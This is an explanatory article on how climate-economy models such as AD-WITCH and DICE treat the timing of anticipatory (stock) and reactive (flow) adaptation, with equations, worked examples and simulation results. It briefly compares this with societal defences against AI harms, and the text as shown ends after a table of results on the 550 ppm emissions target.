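# Anticipatory and Reactive Adaptation in Climate-Economy Models, and the Timing of Defences against AI Harms

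## The choice between preparing for damage and responding to it

Governments can limit the harm from global warming through mitigation, which cuts emissions so that less warming occurs, and adaptation, which reduces the damage that a given amount of warming does. Since the 1990s economists have used computer models to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. In the late 2000s some of them began to split adaptation into kinds: protective works that must be built before the damage occurs, spending that helps only while the damage is happening, and research that makes the other two more effective. The best known of these models is AD-WITCH. Its main result, reported in *Adaptation Can Help Mitigation* (Bosello, Carraro and De Cian, 2013), is that the best plan puts money into mitigation early and leaves the large spending on adaptation for a few decades later.

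Suppose, for example, that the council of a coastal town expects the sea to rise. It can build a sea wall now. It can leave the shore as it is and pump out the water after each flood. Or it can pay engineers to look for cheaper protection and decide about the wall later.

Economists call the wall a stock because most of the cost comes at the start and the protection lasts for decades while the wall slowly wears out. Depreciation is the share of the protection that disappears each year. If a $20 million wall depreciates at 2% a year, the council must spend $400,000 a year to keep it as good as new. Pumping is a flow, because this year's money reduces this year's damage and does nothing for the next. *Modeling adaptation as a flow and stock decision with mitigation* (Felgenhauer and Webster, 2013) describes the trade-off. Flow measures are fairly cheap and easy to scale up or down, but they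 need continual funding and can cope with only so much damage. A stock can hold off more, but it requires a large investment in a design that is hard to change afterwards. If the sea rises more slowly than the council feared, it can run pumps less often, but it can't recover the money it spent on a wall.

*An Analysis of Adaptation as a Response to Climate Change* (Bosello, Carraro and De Cian, 2009), one of the AD-WITCH papers, defines anticipatory adaptation as protective capital that has to be ready when the damage arrives. Reactive adaptation is spending that takes effect at once and must be repeated every period, such as the energy bill for air conditioning or a farmer's yearly change of crops. Adaptation research is R&D that makes other adaptation more effective, and the standard examples are new crops and vaccines. The paper treats this research as "a peculiar form of anticipatory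 adaptation", since its benefits also come later than its costs.

Walls and pumps can partly substitute for each other. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily, as the percentage by which a council minimising its costs would raise its ratio of walls to pumps if pumping became 1% more expensive relative to walls. At zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, while at very high values the council would buy whichever was cheaper. Agrawala, Bosello and colleagues (2011) assume an intermediate value in *Plan or React?*, and farming shows why. Farmers can change what they plant and when, and an irrigation system makes those changes more useful, so the best result needs both.

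How well all of these measures work also depends on who is using them. A pump is little help in a town with no one to maintain it. These background conditions are called adaptive capacity. Agrawala and colleagues divide it into a generic part (income, education, public health, working institutions) and a specific part aimed at climate, such as the knowledge needed to develop drought-resistant crops.

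The council barely considers mitigation, because the town's own emissions are too small to affect the sea. Cutting emissions by a tonne of carbon dioxide slows warming by the same amount wherever it happens, and countries that paid nothing for the cut can share the benefit, so each country is tempted to leave the effort to others. The wall protects only the people behind it, so they have a reason to pay for it whatever others do. Mitigation also takes longer to work. Bosello and colleagues point out that the climate system responds to emission cuts over decades, whereas adaptation is delayed only by planning and building.

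### How the models weigh the options

An integrated assessment model links the economy, emissions, warming and damage in one set of equations. Some of these models only project the effects of a given policy. Others calculate the best policy, and these are the ones that matter for timing. Most of them descend from DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus first developed around 1990. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) describe the current version in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*.

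In the model, a single imaginary planner acts for the whole world. In each five-year step, the planner divides the world's output between consumption, which makes people better off now, and investment, which raises output later. Production causes emissions, which accumulate in the atmosphere and warm the planet. Warming lowers output, so there is less to divide in the next step. The planner can also give up some output to reduce emissions. The computer searches for the choices, over a century or more, that yield the highest total welfare.

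To add up welfare over a century, economists discount later benefits, giving them less weight than the same benefits today. In DICE, the discount rate on goods averages 3.9% a year between 2020 and 2100. At that rate, $1 million of flood damage fifty years from now counts as roughly $148,000 today. Part of the rate reflects the expectation that people will be richer later and will miss a lost dollar less. The rest, the pure rate of time preference, gives less weight to later welfare simply because it is later, and economists disagree sharply about it. Bosello and colleagues ran AD-WITCH with a pure rate that starts at 3% and again with one that starts at 0.1%. If those rates stayed constant, welfare fifty years ahead would keep about 23% of its weight at the higher rate and 95% at the lower. The choice of rate has little effect on the case for pumping, where costs and benefits fall in the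 same year. It matters a good deal for a wall, and even more for emission cuts, because their benefits come later.

The damage function converts temperature into lost output. In the 2023 version of DICE, the share of world output lost is 0.003467 × T², where T is warming in degrees Celsius since pre-industrial times. The loss is 3.1% of output at 3°C and 12.5% at 6°C. Because temperature is squared, damage starts small and grows at an increasing rate, which is a large part of why a planner might delay spending on protection.

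*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls the damage function "the most contested object" in this field. Only about half of the 3.1% comes from published estimates of ordinary climate damage. Another percentage point comes from a study of tipping points, and the modellers added the last half point themselves to allow for whatever the studies leave out. Bilal and Känzig (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, used natural swings in global temperature to estimate the loss, and found that 1°C of warming lowers world output by more than 20% in the long run. The DICE formula gives about a third of one per cent for the same warming. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that their function leaves out effects that depend on how fast the temperature changes. This omission matters for adaptation because the speed of change determines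 whether there is time to build defences.

Older models hid adaptation inside the damage function, by assuming that people would adjust sensibly and counting only the loss that remained. To study adaptation as a choice, modellers had to take that figure apart. Gross damage is what warming would cost if nobody adapted at all. Residual damage is what remains after adaptation. The link between them is the protection level, the share of gross damage that adaptation prevents:

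residual damage = gross damage × (1 − protection level)

Suppose floods would cost the undefended town $10 million a year, and a wall and pumps prevent 60% of that. The residual damage is $4 million a year. If the defences cost $2 million a year, the town's total climate cost is $6 million. The council could prevent 90% of the damage, but Agrawala and colleagues assume that people use the most effective measures first, so each further step costs more than the one before. A planner stops when another dollar of protection would save less than a dollar of damage, so even the best plan leaves some damage.

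DICE also assumes that its planner has perfect foresight, which matters a great deal for timing. The planner knows from the start what every future level of warming will cost and how the price of cutting emissions will change. *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change*, which uses DICE, acknowledges that this is a simplification.

### Durable protection and early action

"Anticipatory" and "reactive" have two meanings in this literature. They can describe how long protection lasts, which is the difference between a stock and a flow. They can also describe whether people act before or after the harm appears.

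*The Science of Adaptation*, by Smit, Burton and colleagues (1999), classifies adaptation separately by timing (anticipatory or reactive) and by temporal scope (short-term or long-term, instantaneous or cumulative). UN-REDD's *Anticipatory adaptation* page takes its definition from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. That definition concerns only timing, so adaptation that comes before anyone observes the impacts is anticipatory whether or not the measure lasts.

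The modellers then merged the two, understandably, since an equation can express durability far more easily than what somebody knew when they signed the contract. Bosello and colleagues reproduce the list with its separate lines and then sort everything into their three kinds. Agrawala and colleagues write that flow adaptation "generally falls within" the reactive category. Kelly de Bruin, a co-author of that paper, goes further in a set of slides, *Distinguishing Between Proactive and Reactive Adaptation to Climate Change*, labelling stock adaptation "anticipatory, planned, public" and flow adaptation "reactive, autonomous, private".

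This is reasonable as a rule of thumb, but a council that builds its sea wall the year after a flood has bought a stock in response to an event, which fits neither label. Such cases are not unusual. After a heat wave in August 2003 caused more than 11,000 excess deaths in France, the government adopted a national plan that included a new alert system. Lecocq and Shalizi (2007), in *Balancing Expenditures on Mitigation of and Adaptation to Climate Change*, use the plan to show how hard it is to separate reactive from anticipatory adaptation, since France adopted it because of one heat wave and in preparation for the next.

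Crossing the two distinctions gives four cases.

| | Before the harm has shown itself | After the harm has shown itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Stock: protection that lasts for years** | A sea wall that a town builds on the strength of a forecast | The heat alert system that France set up after the summer of 2003 |
| **Flow: protection for one period** | Mosquito nets for a district that malaria has not yet reached | Pumping out the streets after a flood |

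A single organisation's work can fall into more than one cell of this table. Lecocq and Shalizi note that setting up and training an emergency team in advance is anticipatory, while sending the team out is reactive. They also note that prevention is often cheaper than dealing with a disaster afterwards, yet governments find it easier to act once the disaster has happened.

Modelling papers now use "anticipatory adaptation" for the stock and "reactive adaptation" for the flow. These terms don't show whether someone acted before or after the evidence came in, so that has to be stated separately. In a model with perfect foresight, the planner knows in the first period how much damage will arrive in 2080 and never learns anything from a flood, so the distinction between acting before and after the evidence doesn't apply. The planner in AD-WITCH puts off most adaptation spending for decades because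 the damage is still small and protection takes only a few years to build. A real council that puts off its wall because it isn't sure the sea will rise is waiting for evidence, even if its spending chart looks like the planner's.

Two lengths of time matter for the real council. Lead time is the time between paying for a defence and having it work, and warning time is the time between the first usable evidence of a harm and its arrival at full scale. Suppose the wall takes twelve years to survey, permit and build. If the tide gauges show the danger twenty years ahead, the council can wait for that evidence and still finish eight years early. If they show it only five years ahead, waiting leaves the town exposed for seven years. Bosello and colleagues set the lead time in AD-WITCH at about five years, although they acknowledge in a footnote that coastal protection can take decades.

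### The same choice in AI policy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) observe that most plans for managing the risks of advanced AI try to control which systems companies build and who can use them. They expect such controls to weaken as training gets cheaper and more developers can afford it, so they also argue for changing the rest of society so that a given AI capability does less harm, an approach they explicitly compare to climate adaptation. An AI defence is a measure of this kind, which reduces the harm done with or by AI systems without restricting the systems themselves. Against cyberattacks on power or water networks, for example, they suggest spare capacity in the network and plans for rapid repair. Some of these defences are durable and others need continued funding. Bernardi and colleagues note that adaptation can come before a harm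 or in response to it, and a government with a limited budget has to choose. Building early risks preparing for the wrong attack or one that never comes, while waiting for an incident to show where the weakness lies may leave too little time to build.

That leaves two questions. The first is when to pay for each kind of protection according to the climate models, and which of their assumptions lead to that result. The second is how much of the result holds for AI defences, where no planner has perfect foresight and nobody knows how much warning there will be.

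## How the AD-WITCH model represents three kinds of adaptation

AD-WITCH adds adaptation to WITCH, an integrated assessment model that researchers at the Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei in Italy developed in the 2000s. WITCH stands for World Induced Technical Change Hybrid. "Induced" means that technologies improve when people pay for research or gain experience using them, and "hybrid" means that the model combines a simple account of economic growth with a detailed account of energy use.

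The model divides the world into twelve regions. The modellers grouped countries by economy, natural resources and energy markets as well as by geography, so Korea, South Africa and Australia form a single region. Each region has its own planner, who has perfect foresight and decides, in five-year steps, how to divide the region's income.

Planners in WITCH invest separately in coal, gas, nuclear, wind, solar and several other technologies, and emissions depend on how much fossil fuel they burn. Two carbon-free technologies, called backstops, start at about ten times the price of their commercial equivalents and become cheaper with research and use. Even after a backstop becomes competitive, it can take over only a small part of the market in each period. In DICE, by contrast, the planner picks the percentage by which to cut emissions, and the cut happens in the same period. A WITCH planner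 who wants low emissions in 2040 has to start paying for research and power plants long before then. This lead time adds to the delay before the climate responds to mitigation.

The modellers can solve WITCH in two ways. In the cooperative solution, one planner maximises the welfare of the whole world. In the non-cooperative solution, each region has a planner who cares only about that region and takes the other regions' plans as given. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no planner could do better by changing their plan alone. Non-cooperative planners pay for adaptation but leave emission cuts almost entirely to others. *Climate Policy and the Optimal Balance between Mitigation, Adaptation and Unavoided Damage* (Bosello, Carraro and De Cian, 2010) uses the cooperative solution for its main results. *Adaptation Can Help Mitigation*, by Bosello and colleagues, starts from the non-cooperative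 solution and lets the regions cooperate only on emissions.

WITCH is still in use. *Snapshot of WITCH*, a March 2026 entry in the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC) documentation, lists 17 regions, five-year steps and a horizon of 2150. WITCH leaves out climate damage by default, and users who want it must add a separate module, according to IAMC's *Climate damages, temperature changes*. The adaptation equations come from the AD-WITCH papers of 2009 to 2014.

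### From warming to residual damage

In each region, gross damage depends on warming, T, in degrees Celsius:

gross damage = a × T + b × T²

The result is a share of the region's output, and the numbers a and b differ between regions. The 2010 version allows any exponent above 1 in the second term, while the 2012 version fixes it at 2. Adaptation then reduces the damage:

residual damage = gross damage ÷ (1 + adaptation)

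"Adaptation" here is a unitless index that rises as the region spends more on protection. The protection level, or the share of gross damage avoided, equals adaptation ÷ (1 + adaptation), so the region suffers all of the gross damage when the index is 0 and half of it when the index is 1.

The wall and pumps in the coastal town prevented 60% of the flood damage, which corresponds to an index of 1.5. To prevent 80%, the town would need an index of 4, and to prevent 90%, an index of 9. Each extra unit of the index prevents less damage than the one before, and no finite index prevents all of it. Bosello and colleagues chose this formula because it was the simplest one with these properties. Agrawala and colleagues note that an earlier comparison with a different formula found only limited differences.

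The last step turns residual damage into lost income:

net output = output before damage ÷ (1 + residual damage)

Suppose the world economy would produce $100 trillion without climate change, and gross damage is 4%. With no adaptation, net output is $96.2 trillion. With an adaptation index of 1, residual damage is 2% and net output is $98.0 trillion, so adaptation saves about $1.9 trillion before subtracting its cost.

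Damage in these equations is a percentage of output, whereas the cost of adaptation is a sum in dollars. If the economy doubles in size, the same wall prevents twice as much loss for the same money. Agrawala and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a dyke can protect a settlement that grows more valuable every year. They also acknowledge that it makes adaptation in AD-WITCH very expensive in the early decades relative to what it saves, which gives planners a reason to wait even before the damage percentage rises. AD-DICE, the other model in their comparison, makes adaptation costs grow with the economy.

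### How the kinds of adaptation combine

A region can't simply add up its walls, its air conditioning and its research to get the adaptation index, because each is worth more when the region also has some of the others. AD-WITCH combines them in pairs with a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

total = (a × X^ρ + b × Y^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

X and Y are the two inputs, a and b are their weights (different from those in the damage equation), and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose each weight is one half and the region has one unit of each input, so the total is 1. The table shows what happens to the total if the region doubles one input or gives it up, at each elasticity that the AD-WITCH papers use.

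| Elasticity (σ) | Total after doubling one input | Total after giving up one input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.17 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.43 | 0.02 |
| 1.4 | 1.44 | 0.09 |

Economists call inputs gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1. A region with none of one input gets nothing from the other if σ is below 1, and very little if σ is just above 1. The important contrast in the table is between 0.2 and the other three values.

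The 2010 version has two of these functions, one inside the other. The inner one combines reactive spending with a stock of knowledge from adaptation research, at an elasticity of 1.4. The outer one combines the result with protective capital, at 0.9:

reactive protection = CES of reactive spending and research knowledge (σ = 1.4)

adaptation = CES of protective capital and reactive protection (σ = 0.9)

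Bosello and colleagues put research on the reactive side because they expected it to do most good in farming and health care, through new crops and vaccines, and they classed adaptation in both sectors as mainly reactive. A drought-resistant seed, for example, makes a farmer's yearly choice of crops more effective but doesn't improve a sea wall. They admit that the classification "may appear counterintuitive", since the benefits of research come years after the spending. They also acknowledge in a footnote that health care can be preventive, but their data covered only the cost of treating disease. The elasticity of 1.4 follows from the same reasoning, since a region with better seeds and medicines can reach a given level of protection with less yearly spending.

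Their reason for choosing 0.9 is weaker. They call it a neutral choice that reflects a balanced literature, but the works they cite discuss whether adaptation and mitigation replace or reinforce each other, which tells us little about walls and pumps.

In an appendix to their 2009 report, Bosello and colleagues raise two concerns about their modelling, one about the role they had given research and the other about the very low damage that their damage function produced before 2040. Because research could improve only reactive measures, the model's planners spent very little on it, and rich regions did most of that spending. In the same appendix, they try a different structure, which became the 2012–13 version of AD-WITCH.

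In that version, research is part of adaptive capacity, where it can make every kind of protection more effective. There are now three functions:

protective measures = CES of protective capital and reactive spending (σ = 1.2)

adaptive capacity = CES of generic capacity and specific capacity (σ = 0.2)

adaptation = CES of protective measures and adaptive capacity (σ = 1.2)

Specific capacity covers research, early warning systems, weather services and climate modelling. Planners build it through investment. They do not control generic capacity, which starts from an index of education and research and grows at the same rate as total factor productivity (the output a region gets from a given amount of labour and capital). Generic capacity starts higher in rich regions but grows faster in poorer ones.

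Bosello and colleagues chose the elasticity of 0.2 because they consider basic development a precondition for any adaptation. A flood warning, for example, is of little use where nobody can broadcast it. With equal weights and one unit of generic capacity, a region with unlimited specific capacity would have only 19% more total capacity than a region with one unit of each. In the model, then, a poor region gains little from spending on dedicated climate research and warning systems until its general development has caught up. Agrawala and colleagues give this as another reason why adaptation starts later in AD-WITCH than in AD-DICE, which has no such capacity term.

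For the other two pairs, the modellers chose a mild degree of substitution after trying several values, and they report that their results hold under many different assumptions about it. This is only partly reassuring, because Agrawala and colleagues acknowledge that no empirical estimates of these elasticities of substitution exist. The tests therefore show how the model behaves over a range that the modellers considered plausible.

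| | 2010 version | 2012–13 version |
|---|---|---|
| Where research belongs | With reactive spending | In specific capacity |
| What research improves | Reactive measures only | Protective capital and reactive measures |
| Generic capacity | Absent | Grows by itself with productivity |
| Protective capital and the reactive side | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1.2 |
| Research and what it combines with | σ = 1.4 (reactive spending) | σ = 0.2 (generic capacity) |

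### What lasts and what has to be paid for

Protective capital carries over from one period to the next:

capital next period = capital this period × (1 − depreciation) + investment this period

Investment adds to capital only in the next period, and each period lasts five years. The model's lead time is therefore five years, whether the investment is in a dyke, a reservoir or a stronger roof.

In the 2012–13 version, Bosello and colleagues set the depreciation rate of protective capital at 10% a year, the same rate WITCH uses for physical capital in general. Specific capacity follows the same equation but loses only 3% a year. Agrawala and colleagues explain the difference by likening protective capital to ordinary infrastructure and specific capacity to human knowledge, which lasts longer.

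Depreciation of 10% a year is fast for a sea wall. Without reinvestment, a region would lose half of its protection in under seven years and almost 90% in twenty. At 3%, it would take about 23 years to lose half. The town's $20 million wall, which cost $400,000 a year to maintain at 2%, would cost $2 million a year at 10%. The higher rate may be about right for pumps and other machinery, but the model has a single pool of protective capital, so dykes depreciate at the same rate.

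Reactive spending needs no equation of this kind because its effects don't carry over from one period to the next. A region with no past reactive spending can start at full scale as soon as damage occurs. This is a strong assumption for health care, where treatment requires hospitals and trained staff. Agrawala and colleagues say that health infrastructure is part of adaptive capacity in AD-WITCH, which leaves only treatment as reactive spending.

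All of this has to fit into each region's budget:

net output = consumption + ordinary investment + energy investment and research + investment in protective capital + reactive spending + investment in specific capacity

The last three items are the planner's adaptation decisions. Money spent on a wall can't go to consumption, factories or wind farms, so the planner adapts only when protection is worth more than those other uses. Generic capacity doesn't appear in the budget because the region gets it for free as it grows.

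### Where the numbers come from

*The Optimal Timing and Investment Size of Mitigation and Adaptation Strategies*, a set of slides by Bosello, Carraro and De Cian (2009), describes how they quantified adaptation. They collected estimates of what each protective measure would cost in each region and what share of the damage it would prevent. They then adjusted the parameters until the model reproduced those figures at a single point, 2060, when the carbon dioxide concentration has doubled from its pre-industrial level and warming has reached about 2.5°C.

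This matters because the model's main results are about timing. The data describe one moment around the middle of the century, and the shapes of the curves determine the values before and after it. For instance, if damage depended only on the square of warming, 1.25°C would do a quarter of the damage of 2.5°C, whether or not anyone had measured the damage at 1.25°C. In a later revision, *Documentation on the development of damage functions and adaptation* (Bosello and De Cian, 2014) added a second point at 4°C, which constrains the damage at high temperatures but not in the early decades.

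AD-WITCH divides the damage into seven categories, taken from earlier work by Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer: agriculture, coasts, health, settlements and ecosystems, leisure, catastrophic events, and "other vulnerable markets", meaning mainly energy and water. It usually assigns a whole category to the kind of adaptation most common in it. It assigns coasts, settlements and water supply to protective capital, and health, leisure, and heating and cooling to reactive spending. In the 2012–13 version, protection against catastrophes consists of early warning and counts as specific capacity.

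The 2009 report by Bosello and colleagues gives the cost of each measure in all twelve regions. The regional costs add up to the following yearly world totals for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

| Measure | Kind of adaptation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigation | Protective capital | $219 billion |
| Settlements and infrastructure | Protective capital | $177 billion |
| Other water supply | Protective capital | $94 billion |
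| Coastal protection | Protective capital | $34 billion |
| Early warning systems | Protective capital | $0.06 billion |
| Heating and cooling | Reactive spending | $20 billion |
| Treatment of disease | Reactive spending | $8 billion |
| Research on crops and health | Research | $8 billion |

About 94% of the $559 billion is protective capital. Sea walls, the standard example in this literature, make up only 6%, while irrigation makes up 39%. If the modellers had classed irrigation as reactive, the share of protective capital would have dropped to about 54%. They had some room to choose, because farming involves both kinds of adaptation. In the 2009 list, water supply is a stock, and farmers' changes of crops and planting dates are a flow with no separate cost. Agrawala and colleagues describe crop adjustments as a flow in their text, but their summary table lists all of agriculture in AD-WITCH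 as a stock. By 2014, Bosello and De Cian had settled on irrigation and water conservation as the main cost of adapting agriculture and classed both as protective capital.

In AD-WITCH, early warning costs $5 million a year in every region, from the United States to sub-Saharan Africa. Agrawala and colleagues cite a study of a warning system for Mexican farmers as the main source on such systems. Because the study covered only one country and one sector, they assumed that early warning prevents only a small share of catastrophic damage elsewhere.

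The next table compares the estimates that Bosello and colleagues drew from published studies with the values in the 2012 version of the model, all for doubled carbon dioxide. Costs and residual damage are percentages of GDP.

| Region | Adaptation cost, studies | Adaptation cost, model | Damage prevented, studies | Damage prevented, model | Residual damage, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.09 | 0.10 | 18% | 22% | 0.40 |
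| Western Europe | 0.18 | 0.27 | 13% | 13% | 1.63 |
| Eastern Europe | 0.37 | 0.18 | 30% | 27% | 0.72 |
| Korea, South Africa, Australia | 0.48 | 0.19 | 16% | 18% | 0.81 |
| Canada, Japan, New Zealand | 0.09 | 0.06 | 20% | 11% | 0.14 |
| Transition economies | 0.28 | 0.15 | 12% | 12% | 0.55 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 1.06 | 0.81 | 34% | 46% | 1.99 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.70 | 0.62 | 21% | 19% | 3.58 |
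| South Asia | 0.49 | 0.68 | 19% | 23% | 3.72 |
| China and Taiwan | 0.20 | 0.11 | 15% | 21% | 0.49 |
| South-East Asia | 0.40 | 0.45 | 18% | 21% | 1.75 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0.13 | 0.24 | 38% | 25% | 0.96 |

The model matches the studies only loosely in several places. Its adaptation cost is less than half of what they suggest for the region of Korea, South Africa and Australia, and nearly double for Latin America. The modellers explain that they couldn't adjust cost, damage and effectiveness separately, because a planner who faces less damage also spends less on protection. They aimed to keep the regions in the right order and accepted errors in the amounts. The amounts also changed a lot between versions. Adaptation prevented 8% of the damage in South Asia in the 2010 version and 23% in the 2012 version, while residual damage in South-East Asia fell from 3.5% of GDP to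 1.75%.

Both of the older damage estimates that the modellers consulted had the transition economies gaining from moderate warming. A planner who gains from warming has no reason to spend on adaptation, but the adaptation studies reported costs for the region. Bosello and colleagues therefore gave it enough damage to make that spending worthwhile.

Specific capacity has the least evidence behind it. Data existed only for farm research and early warning, and Bosello and colleagues thought that counting just those two would heavily underestimate it. They instead set the budget at about 1% of world spending on education and research, a share they call "arbitrarily low", which comes to $164 billion in 2060. They divided this among regions by the share of GDP each spends on education. The total is about twenty times the $8 billion for research in the 2009 figures, so the increase between the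 two versions came largely from a change of method.

In 2014, Bosello and De Cian redefined specific capacity again, building it from four items: the cost of closing the infrastructure gap in poorer countries, education for women, early warning, and farm research. Specific capacity had mostly represented knowledge, but in regions with an infrastructure gap, the cost of closing that gap now makes up about 95% of the total. They also assumed that air conditioning prevents 80% of the harm from heat in rich countries and 40% in poor ones, values they say they chose "quite arbitrarily". The revision also separates the harmful effects of warming from the beneficial ones, so that adaptation reduces only the harm.

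Amirmoeini and Bahn (2026) keep the basic division between stock and flow adaptation in AD-MERGE 2.0, but with improved estimates of damage and adaptation. *Developing data-driven damage and adaptation functions for Integrated Assessment Models*, which supplies estimates for that model, draws on recent observations and modelling of floods, illness, energy use, labour productivity and tourism. Its damage estimates continue a trend in which newer damage functions imply greater harm at the same temperature.

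### When a planner should pay for protective capital

The AD-WITCH papers find the timing of investment by computer and don't give a rule for it. We can derive one from the capital equation by heavily simplifying the model. Suppose the future is certain, a unit of protective capital always costs one dollar, and the interest rate r never changes. The depreciation rate is d, and the lead time is L years.

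A planner who wants one extra unit of wall in service for a single year has to pay a dollar L years before that year begins. A fraction 1 − d of the unit is still standing when the year ends, so the planner can spend that much less on the following year's wall. That saving comes one year after the original payment.

To compare the two amounts, convert both into money at the end of the year of service. The dollar has by then cost L + 1 years of interest, so it counts as (1 + r)^(L+1). The saving has earned L years of interest and counts as (1 − d)(1 + r)^L. Subtracting one from the other gives the cost of having the unit for that year:

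yearly cost of one unit = (r + d) × (1 + r)^L

The extra unit is worth having once the damage it avoids in a year reaches this amount, but the planner must pay for it L years earlier. The first part of the formula, r + d, is like a rent that covers the interest on the dollar and the wear on the wall. The second part is the interest that builds up before the wall is ready.

With an interest rate of 3% and a lead time of five years, the threshold is about 15 cents per dollar of capital if the wall loses 10% a year, and about 6 cents if it loses 2%. Suppose that one unit of wall would avoid 5 cents of damage in 2010 and that this amount grows by 4% a year. It would grow about that fast if the economy grew by 2% a year and warming by 1%, since damage rises with the square of the temperature.

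| Depreciation per year | Threshold per dollar | Avoided damage reaches it | Planner pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (protective capital in AD-WITCH) | 15.1 cents | 2038 | Around 2033 |
| 5% | 9.3 cents | 2026 | Around 2021 |
| 3% (specific capacity in AD-WITCH) | 7.0 cents | 2018 | Around 2013 |
| 2% (the town's wall) | 5.8 cents | Before 2015 | At once |

In the last case, the avoided damage passes the threshold before a wall begun in 2010 could be ready, so the planner has no reason to wait. All four planners have the same forecast and face the same growing danger, but one starts more than twenty years after another only because its wall wears out faster.

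The gap narrows when damage grows faster. If avoided damage grows by 8% a year instead of 4%, it rises from the lower threshold to the higher one in about 12 years instead of 24. Damage climbs steeply in these models, which may help explain why Agrawala and colleagues found that other depreciation rates confirmed their results. A lower interest rate also reduces the threshold, especially for durable protection. Lowering the rate from 3% to 1% cuts the threshold by about 23% for the wall that loses 10% a year, which moves the payment from 2033 to about 2026. For the wall that loses 2% a year, the threshold falls by 46%.

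In a real model, some units avoid more damage than others. The first stretch of wall protects the most exposed houses and passes the threshold early, while later stretches avoid less damage and pass it only once the danger has grown. Applying the rule to each unit therefore produces a gradual build-up. The rule also covers reactive spending, which can be treated as capital that has no lead time and loses all its value in a year. The threshold for this spending is a little over a dollar of avoided damage for every dollar spent, because the spending prevents damage for only one year.

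A longer lead time has two opposing effects on when the planner pays. It forces the planner to pay further in advance, but it also raises the threshold, because the money brings no benefit until the wall is finished. When damage grows slowly, the two effects nearly cancel. In the example with 10% depreciation, the planner pays around 2029 for a wall that takes twenty years to build, only about four years earlier than for one that takes five, and accepts more damage in the meantime. If the interest rate were higher than the growth rate of damage, a longer lead time would delay the payment.

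This holds only while the damage grows smoothly. If the damage stays at zero until a known date and then jumps far above the threshold, a planner who wants protection from the first day has to start the quick wall five years before that date and the slow one twenty years before.

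## What the AD-WITCH simulations found about timing

Bosello, Carraro and De Cian used AD-WITCH to answer two questions. In the 2010 study, a world planner chooses whatever combination of mitigation and adaptation gives the highest welfare. In the 2012–13 study, the modellers fix mitigation in advance by requiring governments to stabilise greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million (counting each gas as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming). Each region then decides how to adapt to the remaining warming.

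In both studies, mitigation starts at once and most adaptation spending comes in the second half of the century, but the size of the mitigation effort differs greatly. The free planner spends about eighteen times as much on adaptation as on mitigation over the century. Under the 550 target, mitigation costs more than adaptation in every period. All sums below are in 2005 dollars.

### A free choice of mitigation and adaptation

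The main run of the 2010 study by Bosello and colleagues uses the standard damage function and a pure rate of time preference that starts at 3%. In this run, the planner cuts emissions by 15% to 19% throughout the century, compared with no climate policy. Yearly spending on adaptation is $2 billion in 2035, then rises to $326 billion in 2060 and nearly $3 trillion in 2100. Their 2009 report gives the mix of adaptation spending for three of the years.

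| Year | Emissions cut | Adaptation spending | Protective capital | Reactive spending | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 18.8% | $2 billion | 99.1% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 2050 | 18.7% | $78 billion | 82.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| 2100 | 15.1% | $2,838 billion | 43.8% | 55.8% | 0.5% |

The planner spends $73 trillion on adaptation by 2100, but only about 1% of that by 2050. Most of the spending up to 2050 goes to protective capital, 85% in developing countries and 97% in rich ones. About 0.5% of the century's total goes to research.

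Without any policy, warming would already cost $584 billion a year in 2035, and almost $14 trillion a year in 2100. The planner lets most of the 2035 damage happen because, in the model, protecting against it would cost more than it saved. In 2050, mitigation prevents 11% of the damage and adaptation prevents 3%. In 2075, mitigation still prevents 11%, but adaptation prevents 28%, rising to 50% in 2100.

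Adaptation therefore prevents far more damage than mitigation. Alone, it would avoid $7.9 trillion of damage in 2100, against $3.1 trillion for mitigation alone and $8.2 trillion for the two together. But the planner maximises welfare, which depends on consumption, and money spent on adaptation can't be consumed. Compared with no policy, mitigation alone raises the century's discounted consumption by 1.18%, adaptation alone by 0.49%, and the combination by 1.23%. Mitigation alone delivers nearly all of the combined gain, though it accounts for only $4 trillion of spending in the combined plan.

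Each strategy also reduces the need for the other. A planner who can adapt lets emissions run 10% higher in 2055, and 30% higher in 2100, than one who can only mitigate. A planner who can't mitigate spends 16% more on adaptation over the century.

The modellers repeated the run with damage about twice as high, with a pure rate of time preference that starts at 0.1%, and with both changes. The next table gives the share of the century's damage that each strategy prevents.

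| Run | Mitigation | Adaptation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard damage, 3% rate | 10% | 34% | 44% |
| Standard damage, 0.1% rate | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Doubled damage, 3% rate | 9.1% | 53% | 62% |
| Doubled damage, 0.1% rate | 43% | 30% | 73% |

The lower discount rate makes mitigation about four times as important and adaptation less important. Doubling the damage raises adaptation's share by about half and hardly changes mitigation's. Bosello and colleagues explain that adaptation, unlike mitigation, also reduces damage in the near term. Whether mitigation or adaptation reduces damage more therefore depends on the discount rate, which is disputed.

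Adaptation spending also comes earlier with doubled damage and the low rate. In that case, 8% of the century's total is spent by 2050, compared with 1% in the main run. The shift is sharpest in rich countries, whose spending up to 2050 rises from about $10 billion to nearly $6 trillion.

### An emissions target set in advance

In their 2012–13 study, Bosello and colleagues assume that the world agrees on the 550 target and keeps to it. Regions receive emission permits in proportion to their population and can trade them freely. The table compares this case with one in which regions adapt but do not mitigate.

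| Cost per year, $ billion | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation: adaptation | 8 | 250 | 2,331 |
| No mitigation: residual damage | 562 | 1,705 | 6,376 |
| 550 target: mitigation | 1,149 | 1,590 | 2,133 |
| 550 target: adaptation | 6 | 136 | 1,021 |
| 550 target: residual damage | 548 | 1,494 | 4,065 |

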